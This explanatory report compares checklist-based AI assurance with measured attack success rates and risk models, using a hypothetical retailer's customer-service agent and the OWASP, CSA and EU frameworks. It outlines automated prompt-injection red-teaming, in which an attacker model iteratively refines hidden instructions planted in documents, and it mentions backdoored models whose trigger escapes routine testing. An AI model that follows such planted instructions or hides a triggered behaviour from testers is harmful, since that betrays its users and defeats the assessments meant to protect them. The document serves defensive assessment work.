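# Pass-Fail Checklists and Continuous Risk Estimates in AI Assurance

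## What a pass-fail verdict and a risk estimate each say

AI assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence in the safety or security of an AI system, and presenting it to people who did not build the system, such as buyers, regulators, insurers and a company's own board. The term came from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is.

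Assessors evaluate AI systems in two main ways. Some compare the system with a fixed list of requirements and mark each one met or not met. Others attack the system repeatedly and estimate how often it fails, under what kind of attack and with what harm. People in the field disagree about which kind of result should decide whether a system goes into use.

### One agent, assessed twice

Suppose an online retailer wants to buy a customer-service agent. The agent is a language model, a program that produces text, connected to the retailer's order records and payment system so it can answer questions, look up deliveries and issue refunds. Before buying, the retailer pays for two assessments.

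One assessor works through a checklist and finds every required control in place. A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a failure, such as a cap on the size of a refund or a log of everything the agent does with the payment system. The requirements can be very concrete. For example, one of the 191 in OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a public catalogue, is to verify that an agent's login credentials change on a set schedule.

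The other assessor makes 1,000 attacks on the agent, one for each of 1,000 goals, such as getting a refund for an order nobody placed or another customer's address. Some attacks are jailbreaks, in which a user's input gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Others are prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a delivery note, and the model follows them against its user's interest. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this *indirect* prompt injection because its glossary also uses "prompt injection" for instructions that a user types in directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection as the top security risk of language models for the third year running, despite few recorded incidents.

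Three of the 1,000 attacks work, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.3%. The ASR is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved under a stated test procedure.

The checklist result lets the retailer hold the seller to specific controls. The retailer knows that a refund cap exists, that somebody can look up afterwards what the agent did, and that staff can switch it off. Testing the agent with a thousand attacks would not establish most of this, such as whether the logs are kept for a year. If the agent had failed a requirement, the retailer would also know what to ask the seller to fix. But the retailer doesn't learn how often an attack gets past all the controls together. An agent that yields to 3 attacks in 1,000 and one that yields to 300 can both have every control on the list and so get the same result.

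The test does tell those two agents apart, though less sharply than "0.3%" suggests. Another 1,000 attacks of the same kind might have produced one success, or six, with the agent unchanged. A confidence interval shows how far chance of that sort could have moved the result. The exact version looks for the underlying success rates that fit the count. If the agent's true rate were 0.87%, a test of this size would turn up three or fewer successes only about 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were 0.06%, it would turn up three or more only about 2.5% of the time. Rates beyond those two sit badly with what the assessor saw, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to about 0.87%. (The 95% belongs to the method. If assessors repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.)

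The top of that range is about fourteen times the bottom. A retailer that faces 10,000 attacks of this kind in a year should expect about 30 to succeed, but the test results are consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 6 to 87.

The confidence interval accounts only for sampling variation, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from systematic mismeasurement. If the 1,000 attacks look nothing like what real fraudsters send, or if the judge misses leaks that a customer would notice, the interval is centered on the wrong number. Another 100,000 attacks of the same sort would narrow the interval without reducing that error. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the assessor produced the 1,000 by rewording twenty basic tricks, the interval should be wider, probably much wider.

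The 0.3% is an ASR, the chance that an attack works if somebody makes it, and not a risk. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). To estimate the risk, the retailer also needs to know how many attacks to expect and how much harm a successful one does. For example, three attacks that each exposed the customer database would do more harm than three that each won a £5 voucher.

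*Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that the Act also refers to risks to fundamental rights, which brings in a qualitative reading as well as the calculation the legal definition seems to call for. In practice, the Act sorts systems into levels. In *Risk levels*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, puts customer service chatbots among the applications that face no rules or minimal ones, such as a duty of transparency. So the retailer mostly has to decide for itself what evidence to ask for.

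Real buyers may see less than this imaginary one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025) covers a company that sells customer-service agents and holds a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The certificate requires quarterly attack tests and a yearly review of controls, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* likewise describes both adversarial testing and structured audit. Testers have therefore attacked the agent and counted its failures, but the public entry gives the standard's name, its version and a date in July 2025, with no failure rate. Fin, which also sells such agents, presents the standard to buyers in its *AIUC-1 Certification* as a structured way to assess whether risks "have been tested and managed". A buyer could accept this description of the work done without learning how often the agent fails.

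### Three yes-or-no questions

Three separate questions each have a yes-or-no answer: whether a control is in place, whether one attack succeeded, and whether the system should go into use. Calling the checklist binary and the estimate continuous treats them as one question.

*Response to Consultation* uses a hypothetical case to distinguish evidence that controls exist, testing, and the approval decision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the firm behind AIUC-1, wrote it for a consultation on how financial institutions should adopt AI. In the case, an agent might attempt a refund it has no authority to make or call the wrong payment tool. The evidence that controls exist consists of the settings that restrict the agent's tools, its transaction limits, the records of its tool calls and, in some deployments, human approval for sensitive actions. A separate test tries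 to make the agent take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The record of the decision covers the acceptance criteria, the findings, the fixes and retests, the remaining risk and any conditions on approval. The institution, not the assessor or the seller, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Whether a control is in place is often the easiest of these questions to answer, but a control can be in place and still be too weak. A refund cap of £10,000, for example, counts as a refund cap but may be too high to prevent serious losses. AIUC therefore asks for evidence of both how a control is designed and whether it worked once the system was running. A "no" also leaves open what should be done about the failed control. US federal policy requires an agency that marks a security control as "other than satisfied" to prepare either a plan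 for fixing it or a recorded decision about the risk. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had prepared neither for 11 such controls on one of its systems.

Whether one attack succeeded is up to the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model. The judge gives each goal a 1 or a 0, and the ASR is the average:

ASR = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

where n is the number of goals and each x is a 1 or a 0. For the retailer's agent that means three ones and 997 zeros. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the average as an estimate of an underlying success probability, which holds for a particular population of goals and particular test conditions. So the continuous estimate consists entirely of pass-fail verdicts, 1,000 of them, and each one throws something away. The £5 voucher and the customer database both score 1. A reply that gives away half an address has to go one way or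 the other. Even the unit needs care, because the rate counts goals. Had the assessor pursued 100 goals with ten tries at each, and had the three successes fallen on three different goals, the same 1,000 attempts would have given an ASR of 3%.

The retailer still has to decide whether to use the agent after seeing the estimate, and the data don't determine which decision rule it should follow. Suppose it will tolerate at most one successful attack in 200, or 0.5%. The measured rate of 0.3% is under that limit, but the top of the interval, 0.87%, is over it. A retailer that goes by the measured rate buys the agent. A more cautious one, which wants the whole interval below the limit, turns it down or pays for more testing. If attacks kept succeeding at the same rate, it would take about 5,000 attempts to bring the top of the interval under 0.5%.

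A pass-fail verdict can come with conditions, and AIUC lists conditional approval, restriction and suspension among the possible outcomes. Each condition is still a smaller yes-or-no decision, such as whether the agent may issue refunds under £50 without a human. AIUC also says that a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions is a reason to reassess. This applies to a completed checklist as much as to a success rate.

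### What the decision rests on

Both traditions start from yes-or-no observations and end in a yes-or-no decision. They differ on what the assessor should record in between and which part of that record the decision should be based on.

Official definitions of assurance allow for either a pass-fail verdict or a risk estimate. NIST's glossary entry *Security Assurance* collects several from different standards. In one, assurance means grounds for confidence that the intended security controls are effective, and in another it means grounds for "justified confidence" that a claim about security or privacy holds now or will hold. Someone who starts from the controls is nearly finished once the controls pass, but someone who starts from a claim has to write it down ("fewer than one in 200 attacks of this kind succeeds") and look for evidence about it. The controls are part of that evidence, and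 perhaps a small part.

The UK government recommends combining several techniques, with more of them for high-risk uses. It suggests qualitative assessment where uncertainty is high and quantitative assessment for what can be measured objectively. Its examples of quantitative assessment include both conformity with a legal requirement and performance on a metric, so its distinction between qualitative and quantitative does not match the one between pass-fail checklists and continuous risk estimates.

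Using both is sensible, but it doesn't settle the choice when the two results conflict. Suppose the retailer has offers from two sellers. The first agent meets every requirement on the checklist, and 3% of attacks on it succeed. For the second, only 0.3% succeed, but it fails the checklist because its login credentials never change. The retailer could reasonably choose either one. If it follows the checklist, it gets the agent that attackers beat ten times as often. The agent with the lower rate might be open to control by a former employee with an old password, and none of the 1,000 attack prompts tested anything close to that.

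Defenders of checklists would base the decision on controls that any competent assessor can verify. Advocates of measurement would base it on attack success rates at a stated attempt budget (the number of tries an attacker gets), and on risk estimates calculated by multiplying probabilities along the chain of events from attack to harm. A third group would keep the verdict but have someone argue for it from estimates in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The three groups disagree on five points. The first two are whether systems that pass a checklist go on to suffer less harm, and whether attack success rates are valid measures of safety at all. The groups also have different expectations about attackers who change method in response to the defence, and about failures too rare to appear in any practical test. Finally,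 they give different advice when assessors move from one retailer's agent to a model that thousands of products share.

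## The case for checklists

Defenders of checklists work from several kinds of document. Some rank the ways AI systems go wrong, some list requirements that an assessor marks as met or not met, and some are laws. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is probably the best known. It is a ranking, but buyers and auditors often use it as a set of requirements.

### A ranking of risks that people use as a test

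The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. The current edition of its list (OWASP, 2026) is dated 3 August 2026 and is meant to guide developers and security teams on the most critical risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs). The table gives the ten risks and their places in the previous edition.

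| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Something the model reads changes its behaviour in a way the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches somebody with no right to it |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs, and does damage with them |
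| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software component from outside turns out to be compromised |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the training data, or material the model later retrieves |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up huge computing bills or exhaust capacity |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or a program acts on a plausible wrong answer |
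| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions or tool descriptions that the developer meant to keep from them |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the search system that feeds documents to the model leak data or let attackers steer it |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

Like NIST's glossary, OWASP also counts instructions that a user types as prompt injection, so the entry takes in many jailbreaks.

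The list has no legal force, and OWASP describes such documents as awareness and guidance. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), an article by a company that sells attack testing, reports that auditors and large buyers treat them as a baseline anyway. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) instruct auditors to compare a developer's practices with OWASP's list, among other references.

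A list of risks works poorly as a test because an agent can't pass or fail on a risk such as prompt injection until someone decides what counts as dealing with it. One assessor might accept an input filter and another might want to see a hundred attacks fail, and both could report that the agent passed.

The assessor's access also limits which categories they can test. Someone who can only chat with the retailer's agent can try to slip it instructions, but can't see where the model came from or who can alter the documents it searches. Respan advises assessors to label such categories as untested rather than include them in a general pass. It also advises them to record which edition they used, because the category numbers change between editions. A RAND guide, for example, labels some of its controls "LLM06: Sensitive Information Disclosure", which was the right number in 2023. In the 2025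 edition LLM06 meant excessive agency, and it now means unbounded consumption.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

Before 2026, OWASP ranked the risks entirely by judgement, with practitioners voting on which mattered most. For the new edition, the project's leaders checked the vote against recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, they gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. They built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), which picked out 6,639 incidents (86%) detailed enough to assign to a risk. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

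To see what those weights do, suppose each source gives every risk a score between 0 and 1. A risk that gets 0.9 from the voters and 0.1 from the incidents ends up with

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the two scores are swapped, the risk ends up with 0.30. Strong votes can keep a risk near the top even if it has few incidents, but a long record of incidents can raise a risk with weak votes only part of the way. The project's leaders intended this. They didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners, but they wanted a wide gap between votes and incidents to be able to move a risk by a tier.

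Misinformation had the widest gap between its rank in the vote, near the bottom, and its rank in the incident record, near the top. It finished seventh, two places higher than before. Excessive agency ranked similarly in both and rose from sixth to third.

Prompt injection had the opposite problem to misinformation. It came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the list's explanation, a "defense effect". Teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the danger.

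This is plausible. Health authorities don't drop a vaccine because it has made the disease rare. But a low count could have other causes. Companies may have no reason to report injections to vulnerability databases, which mostly record flaws in published software. A classifier might file an injection that leaked customer data under sensitive information disclosure. Attackers may rarely use the technique, or the voters may worry about it too much. Incident counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't include the number of attempts or of systems exposed. Comparing organisations that defend themselves well against injection with those that barely try would help. If good defences explain the low count, the second group should have far more injection incidents for its size.

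Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which also seems hard to reconcile with a strong defence effect. Both claims can be true if the defences that work are mostly external limits on what the model can reach. The 2026 edition recommends such limits.

If the defence effect is real, it is a good reason to leave the contents of a checklist to experts, because a list based on incident counts would lose precautions as soon as they worked. If it isn't real, practitioners may have spent three years putting the wrong risk first.

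### Two requirements and the evidence for them

OWASP's AISVS, which contains the credentials requirement, supplies the specific controls that the Top 10 leaves out. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which cover topics such as training data integrity, access control, agents, and logging and monitoring. Each requirement has one of three levels: Level 1 for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure and other valuable targets. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production, which would include the retailer's agent.

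Choosing a level requires judging risk, and OWASP states that AISVS doesn't define a method for assessing risk. So an assessment against the checklist starts from a risk estimate someone made elsewhere, perhaps informally.

Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The credentials are the keys or tokens the agent uses to log in to other systems, such as the retailer's payment system. Rotating them means replacing them, so that a stolen key stops working after a while.

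An undemanding auditor might accept a written policy, but a more careful one would ask for a list of every credential the agent uses, the setting that replaces each one, and the log of replacements over the past six months or so. The auditor could then test whether the payment system rejects an old key. In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance similarly tells auditors to confirm that controls exist for rotating and revoking tokens, and to look for a record of how sensitive credentials are used.

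All of this is ordinary audit work, and two competent auditors should reach the same answer. But the requirement lets the developer choose how often to replace keys. A key copied at a random moment works for another 15 days on average if the developer replaces keys every 30 days, and for about six months if it replaces them once a year. Both schedules are "defined", so both meet the requirement, though neither does much to stop a thief who needs the key for only an hour.

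The chapter on adversarial robustness, which covers attempts to trick or misuse the model, is harder to audit. *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, a Japanese edition of the chapter, keeps the English text of what appears to be a pre-1.0 draft. In that draft, requirement 11.1.1 is to verify that guardrails "are enforced to prevent the model from generating disallowed content categories". Guardrails here are measures that make the model refuse a request or give a safe answer instead of a harmful one.

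An auditor could check in the settings that the guardrails are switched on, but this shows only that they exist. Alternatively, the auditor could send the model requests for disallowed content and check its responses. Taken literally, "prevent" means that the content never appears, which no finite number of requests can establish. The auditor has to choose how many requests to send, how sophisticated to make them and how many failures to tolerate, because the requirement doesn't specify any of these.

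The number of requests an auditor sends can easily decide the result. Suppose the guardrails fail on 2% of the requests an auditor might send. An auditor who sends 20 has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), while one who sends 2,000 should expect to see about 40. The first auditor would probably mark the requirement as met, and the second might well mark it as unmet.

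The next requirement in the draft, 11.1.2, concerns a suite of tests, including jailbreak attempts, that the developer keeps under version control. An auditor can check this by looking at the suite's history in the developer's records. The history shows that the developer has the tests, but not how the model did on them.

OWASP's companion wiki gives auditors some help with evidence. For each of the 191 requirements, it describes the attack the requirement guards against, the steps and documents an audit should include, and the gaps in current tools and research. Even so, while a pass on credential rotation shows how the system was configured, guardrails that pass still fail at some rate, which the auditor may not have measured.

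### ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Controls Matrix and the EU AI Act

Another checklist, ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard from December 2023 that applies to the organisation. An auditor checks that the company has made people responsible for its AI systems, assesses the risks, acts on what it finds and reviews its own performance. A certified seller could still offer the retailer a weak agent, but the certificate would be evidence that the seller has a routine for finding out whether its agents are weak.

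The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of controls for AI services. The alliance released audit guidelines for version 1.1 in June 2026. The controls can be very brief. One reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." Under the guidelines, auditors checking this control ask for a list of the agents' roles and verify that the developer has defined and approved what each one may do and which other systems it may call. The matrix requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The guidelines call for auditors to use professional judgement, because both the technology and the rules are changing quickly.

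The EU AI Act turns some requirements into legal duties, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A provider of such a system has to manage risks, govern its data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys.

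Detailed instructions for meeting the duties are meant to come from harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU recognises for this purpose. Until those arrive, the *Cybersecurity guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers non-binding practical recommendations. The Act also leaves room for measurement, since Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand. A provider that has set its threshold honestly can therefore breach the Act if its system fails to meet it.

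OWASP's own material also includes a graded scale. An appendix to the 2026 Top 10 links the ten risks to nine other frameworks, and Invicti's list of these includes the AICM and OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Scoring systems of this kind rate the severity of each weakness as a number, so that a team can decide which to fix first. The score does not estimate how often attackers will get through the whole system.

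### What defenders say for checklists

The simplest argument for checklists is that they stop people from forgetting what others have already learned. For example, SC Media, in a summary produced with OWASP, relays the advice that developers should assume users will discover a model's hidden instructions and should keep passwords out of them. An auditor can search the instructions for a password in a few minutes, but a team in a hurry might never think to look unless the check is on a list.

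A list also directs attention to failures that attack tests tend to miss. Respan describes poisoned models that behave normally until they meet a particular trigger, so that routine testing passes. The assessor's 1,000 attacks on the retailer's agent would be very unlikely to contain the trigger. Somebody who checks the model file's digital signature and the records of where it came from has at least some chance of noticing that an attacker has swapped it. (The signature would be no help if the original developer had trained the model on poisoned data.)

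Checklists suit contracts, too. OWASP suggests that buyers cite particular requirements, and it locks each release of AISVS, so v1.0-C9.4.3 will have the same wording in three years. If the seller stops rotating credentials, the retailer can prove a breach from the logs. Buyers can instead require an attack success rate below 0.5%, but that clause is harder to draft because it has to specify the attacks, the attempt budget and the judge. Disputes would also be harder to settle, since the two sides could still argue over whether a result of 0.6% was bad luck.

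Cost is another advantage of checklists. The Top 10 and AISVS are free, and OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new Top 10 in its first 48 hours. A small team can set a refund cap without knowing any statistics. The advantage is probably shrinking, since companies now sell automated attack testing and Respan lets customers start free. Working through 191 requirements properly isn't cheap either, but a small team that fails one usually knows what to fix.

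The best-supported argument concerns limits that hold even when an attacker fools the model. Web developers have a good solution to a similar problem with databases, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data separately so that the database can't treat data as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because the developer's instructions, the customer's message and the text of a delivery note all reach it in one stream. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation therefore lowers the probability of an injection without bringing it to zero.

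The authors of the 2026 list conclude that developers should "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", in a passage that Invicti quotes, and should design the system around the model so that nothing important breaks. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, summarises how Wilson would do it:

- give the agent read-only tools in place of general connectors
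- make its requests under the user's own restricted identity
- put a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and other systems
- ask a human to approve anything that would be hard to reverse.

Constantin points out that Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security company. Many of the people who recommend such controls also sell them.

The commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the retailer can check it with some arithmetic. Suppose the payment system refuses any refund above £50 that the agent requests, and stops the agent's refunds altogether once they reach £500 in a day. Fraudulent refunds through the agent then can't cost more than £182,500 in a year. That limit holds whether the attack success rate is 0.3%, 3% or 100%, even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. The estimate from the 1,000 attacks is far lower, at £1,500 a year, if each of the 30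 or so successful attacks that the retailer expects gets one £50 refund. But unlike the limit, that estimate depends on real attackers behaving like the testers.

Limits have drawbacks. Once the agent has paid out £500, honest customers have to wait for a person, and a malicious one could use up the allowance on purpose. Limits also work only where someone has set them, and a company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know it has. According to Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another article by a security vendor, most of these techniques are about twenty years old and carry over to AI, but very few large companies have a reliable inventory of which AI components can take actions and what they can reach.

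*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese technology site, tried to count how many of the ten risks this approach covers. Eric read the recommended mitigations for each risk and found that for six of them, the mitigations amount to minimal permissions, authorisation outside the model, or checks on output before anything uses it. The other four risks were supply chain, poisoning, unbounded consumption and misinformation. With hard spending caps, the approach would arguably cover unbounded consumption too.

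Misinformation is a more serious gap. The retailer's agent needs no special permission to tell a customer, wrongly, that she has 90 days to return a coat. A policy checkpoint wouldn't catch the error, because the agent hasn't asked another system to do anything. Misinformation is one of the most reported failures in the incident record, and the best argument for checklists barely applies to it.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts the whole approach. He told ReversingLabs that people can review and approve conventional software because it is a fixed object, but an agent produces its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He would rather build systems that detect failures quickly and adapt, and would give agents more freedom to repair themselves. His point about approval is a good one against any checklist item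 that certifies how a model will behave. It is much weaker against a refund cap, which limits the effects of an agent's behaviour without anyone having to predict it. Fast detection would be a useful addition, but at least one customer may already have lost money or data by the time it works.

### When a requirement includes a test

Defenders of checklists argue that a good one makes auditors check more than whether a control is in place. This is their reply to the usual objection that a control can be in place and still be too weak, like the £10,000 refund cap. They can point to the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines. For input validation, auditors must confirm that the developer regularly has people attack the application, that some attacks are multilingual and some use images or sound, and that the findings lead to improvements. Auditors also verify whether the control is monitored effectively.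 Under a separate control on metrics, they review how the results affect deployment decisions.

An auditor who did all this would catch a seller that had bought a filter and never tested it. This answers the crudest version of the objection, and it means a checklist audit can include a good deal of attack testing.

But these steps don't include a failure rate at which the application fails the audit. Imagine a seller that attacks its agent every quarter and finds that 30% of attacks succeed. It records this, makes some improvements, gets the rate down to 25% and schedules the next round. It has followed the guidelines, and so has a competitor whose agent has an attack success rate of 0.3%. A sensible auditor would probably treat the two differently, but that would be the auditor's own judgement, and another auditor might not do the same. The result also depends on who picks the attacks, because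 a seller can report steady progress by reusing ones it has already fixed.

Checklist writers could solve this by including a number, such as "fewer than one in 200 attacks from this suite succeeds". That item would distinguish the two sellers, but it would also be a measured rate with a pass mark, and anyone relying on it would need to know whether the rate measures what it should. Defenders of checklists who answer the objection this way concede that, for this kind of control, the assurance comes from the measurement.

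A few pass-fail tests can support a fairly general conclusion about a limit that ordinary code enforces. If an agent's refunds are capped at £50, an auditor can log in with the agent's own credentials and ask the payment system for £51. If the system refuses, it should also refuse later requests above the cap, even if an attacker has manipulated the model, because the rule only compares the requested amount with the cap. The auditor would then need to test each of the other routes by which money can leave. The auditor learns much less when the model itself refuses a request, since the same request in different words may succeed.

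## The case for measured rates and risk models

A model that refuses a request may comply when the request is reworded, so advocates of measurement would have an assessor send many versions and measure how often the model complies. They would then use this attack success rate as one input to a risk estimate.

### How assessors measure a success rate

The software security company Snyk scores language models on how risky they are to use in agents. *How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026) explains how the company arrives at the scores.

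The testers first choose goals that an agent should never carry out, such as sending a file of secrets to an outside address or telling an employee what a colleague earns. For each goal, they build a setting with tools, data and instructions, and they test every model in that same setting.

The testers then attack the agent. For a prompt injection, they leave a gap in something the agent will read, such as a bill or a comment in a source file, and a language model acting as the attacker fills it with hidden instructions. Another model scores how far the agent followed them, and the attacking model uses the score to write a better version. Before each new version, the software rewinds the agent to the moment before it read the document, so every version starts from the same point. The loop ends when an attack works or the attacker's budget runs out.

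Next, a judge decides whether the attacker achieved the goal. Where possible, the judge is a simple rule, such as checking whether the outside address received the secret. This rule works regardless of how the agent encoded the file or what it told the user. When a goal can only be checked by reading the text, such as obtaining a convincing phishing message, Snyk uses a language model as the judge and calibrates it against examples that people have labelled. This judge has to ignore harmful text that the attacker supplied and the agent only repeated.

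The testers then combine the verdicts. Snyk sets several tasks for each goal and calculates the share that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that the rule for combining verdicts determines which probability the test estimates.

The last step is to report an interval, which matters most when each run is expensive. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test of how well models can carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, a rate of 20%, but the exact 95% interval is about 3% to 56%.

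### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Assessors often report the chance that a single attempt works, but an attacker can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of K independent tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each try has a p = 1% chance of success and the attacker makes K = 100 independent tries, the chance that every try fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The table gives this chance for some other values of p and K.

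| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

When the chance p that a single try succeeds is small, cutting p tenfold means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same overall chance of success. This is a meaningful gain if each try costs the attacker money or risks a blocked account, but a small one if a script can send 1,000 messages overnight.

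The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of working and that the tries are independent. If instead one goal in 100 can be achieved by any attack and the rest by none, the average rate on a single try is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 tries at every goal achieves only one in 100. So with a fixed method of attack, a single-try rate of 1% could correspond to a rate anywhere from 1% to 63% after 100 tries. An assessor who wants to know the rate at 100 tries should make 100 tries. Attackers who learn from their failures may do better than the formula predicts.

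### From a rate to a risk

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for systems such as nuclear reactors and spacecraft, whose worst accidents happen too rarely to estimate their rate by counting them. They break an accident into events they can study separately, estimate a probability for each event, and combine the estimates. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

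If an accident requires every event in a sequence, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, calculating each one on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. If either of two independent routes is enough, and their probabilities are a and b, the analyst uses 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For example, if a burglar tries both the door and the window, with a 20% chance at the door and a 10% chance at the window, the chance of getting in is 28%.

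Suppose an American bank has an agent that can change customers' payment details. The bank expects 1,000 malicious attempts a month, of which 0.5% succeed. One success in ten causes a financial loss before anybody notices, and the average loss is $200,000. The expected loss per month is

1,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 × $200,000 = $100,000.

The bank should expect one loss every two months. In about 61% of months it will lose nothing, and in the others it will typically lose $200,000 or more, so it won't lose $100,000 in any actual month.

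Attack testing supplies only the 0.5% success rate. The bank can perhaps estimate the number of attempts from its logs and the size of a loss from past fraud. The 10% chance that a successful attack causes a loss is harder to estimate, because it depends on how quickly staff notice a changed account number and whether another bank can freeze the money. If that chance is really 1%, the expected loss is $10,000 a month. If every success causes a loss, it is $1 million. Another 100,000 test attacks would establish the success rate almost exactly but would hardly narrow this hundredfold range.

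### Recent risk models for AI

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind for criminals who use AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of cyberattack for SaferAI, a research organisation, following the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The researchers estimated every factor first for criminals who get no real help from AI, then for criminals with AI of various abilities.

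One of the nine covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. To estimate how many groups do this, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services. They assumed that roughly 200 were skilled teams of about ten people, that 40% of those went after companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That left about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

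For the number of attempts, they had three rough figures. Staffing suggested that a team could manage about 150 a year. Past successes suggested 350. The third figure, 400, came from assuming that a team needs about one paid ransom a month to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the central values gives 2,000 attempts a year, but the low ends give 75 and the high ends 20,000. (Both factors are unlikely to sit at the same extreme, so the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller.)

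This calculation is unusually transparent, so a reader can see where it is weak. The 350 and the 400 both depend on an assumed success rate of about 10%. If the true rate were 20%, the same number of past successes would imply half as many attempts. The success rate and the number of attempts are therefore linked, and a model that varies them separately will include combinations that contradict the number of past successes it started from.

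There is almost no data on how AI changes these factors, so the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts. They chose two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and asked what would happen if criminals had an AI system that could solve problems up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and answered again. To combine the answers, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation, and the spread of the results represents the experts' uncertainty.

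*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the work, reports that consulting experts on one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

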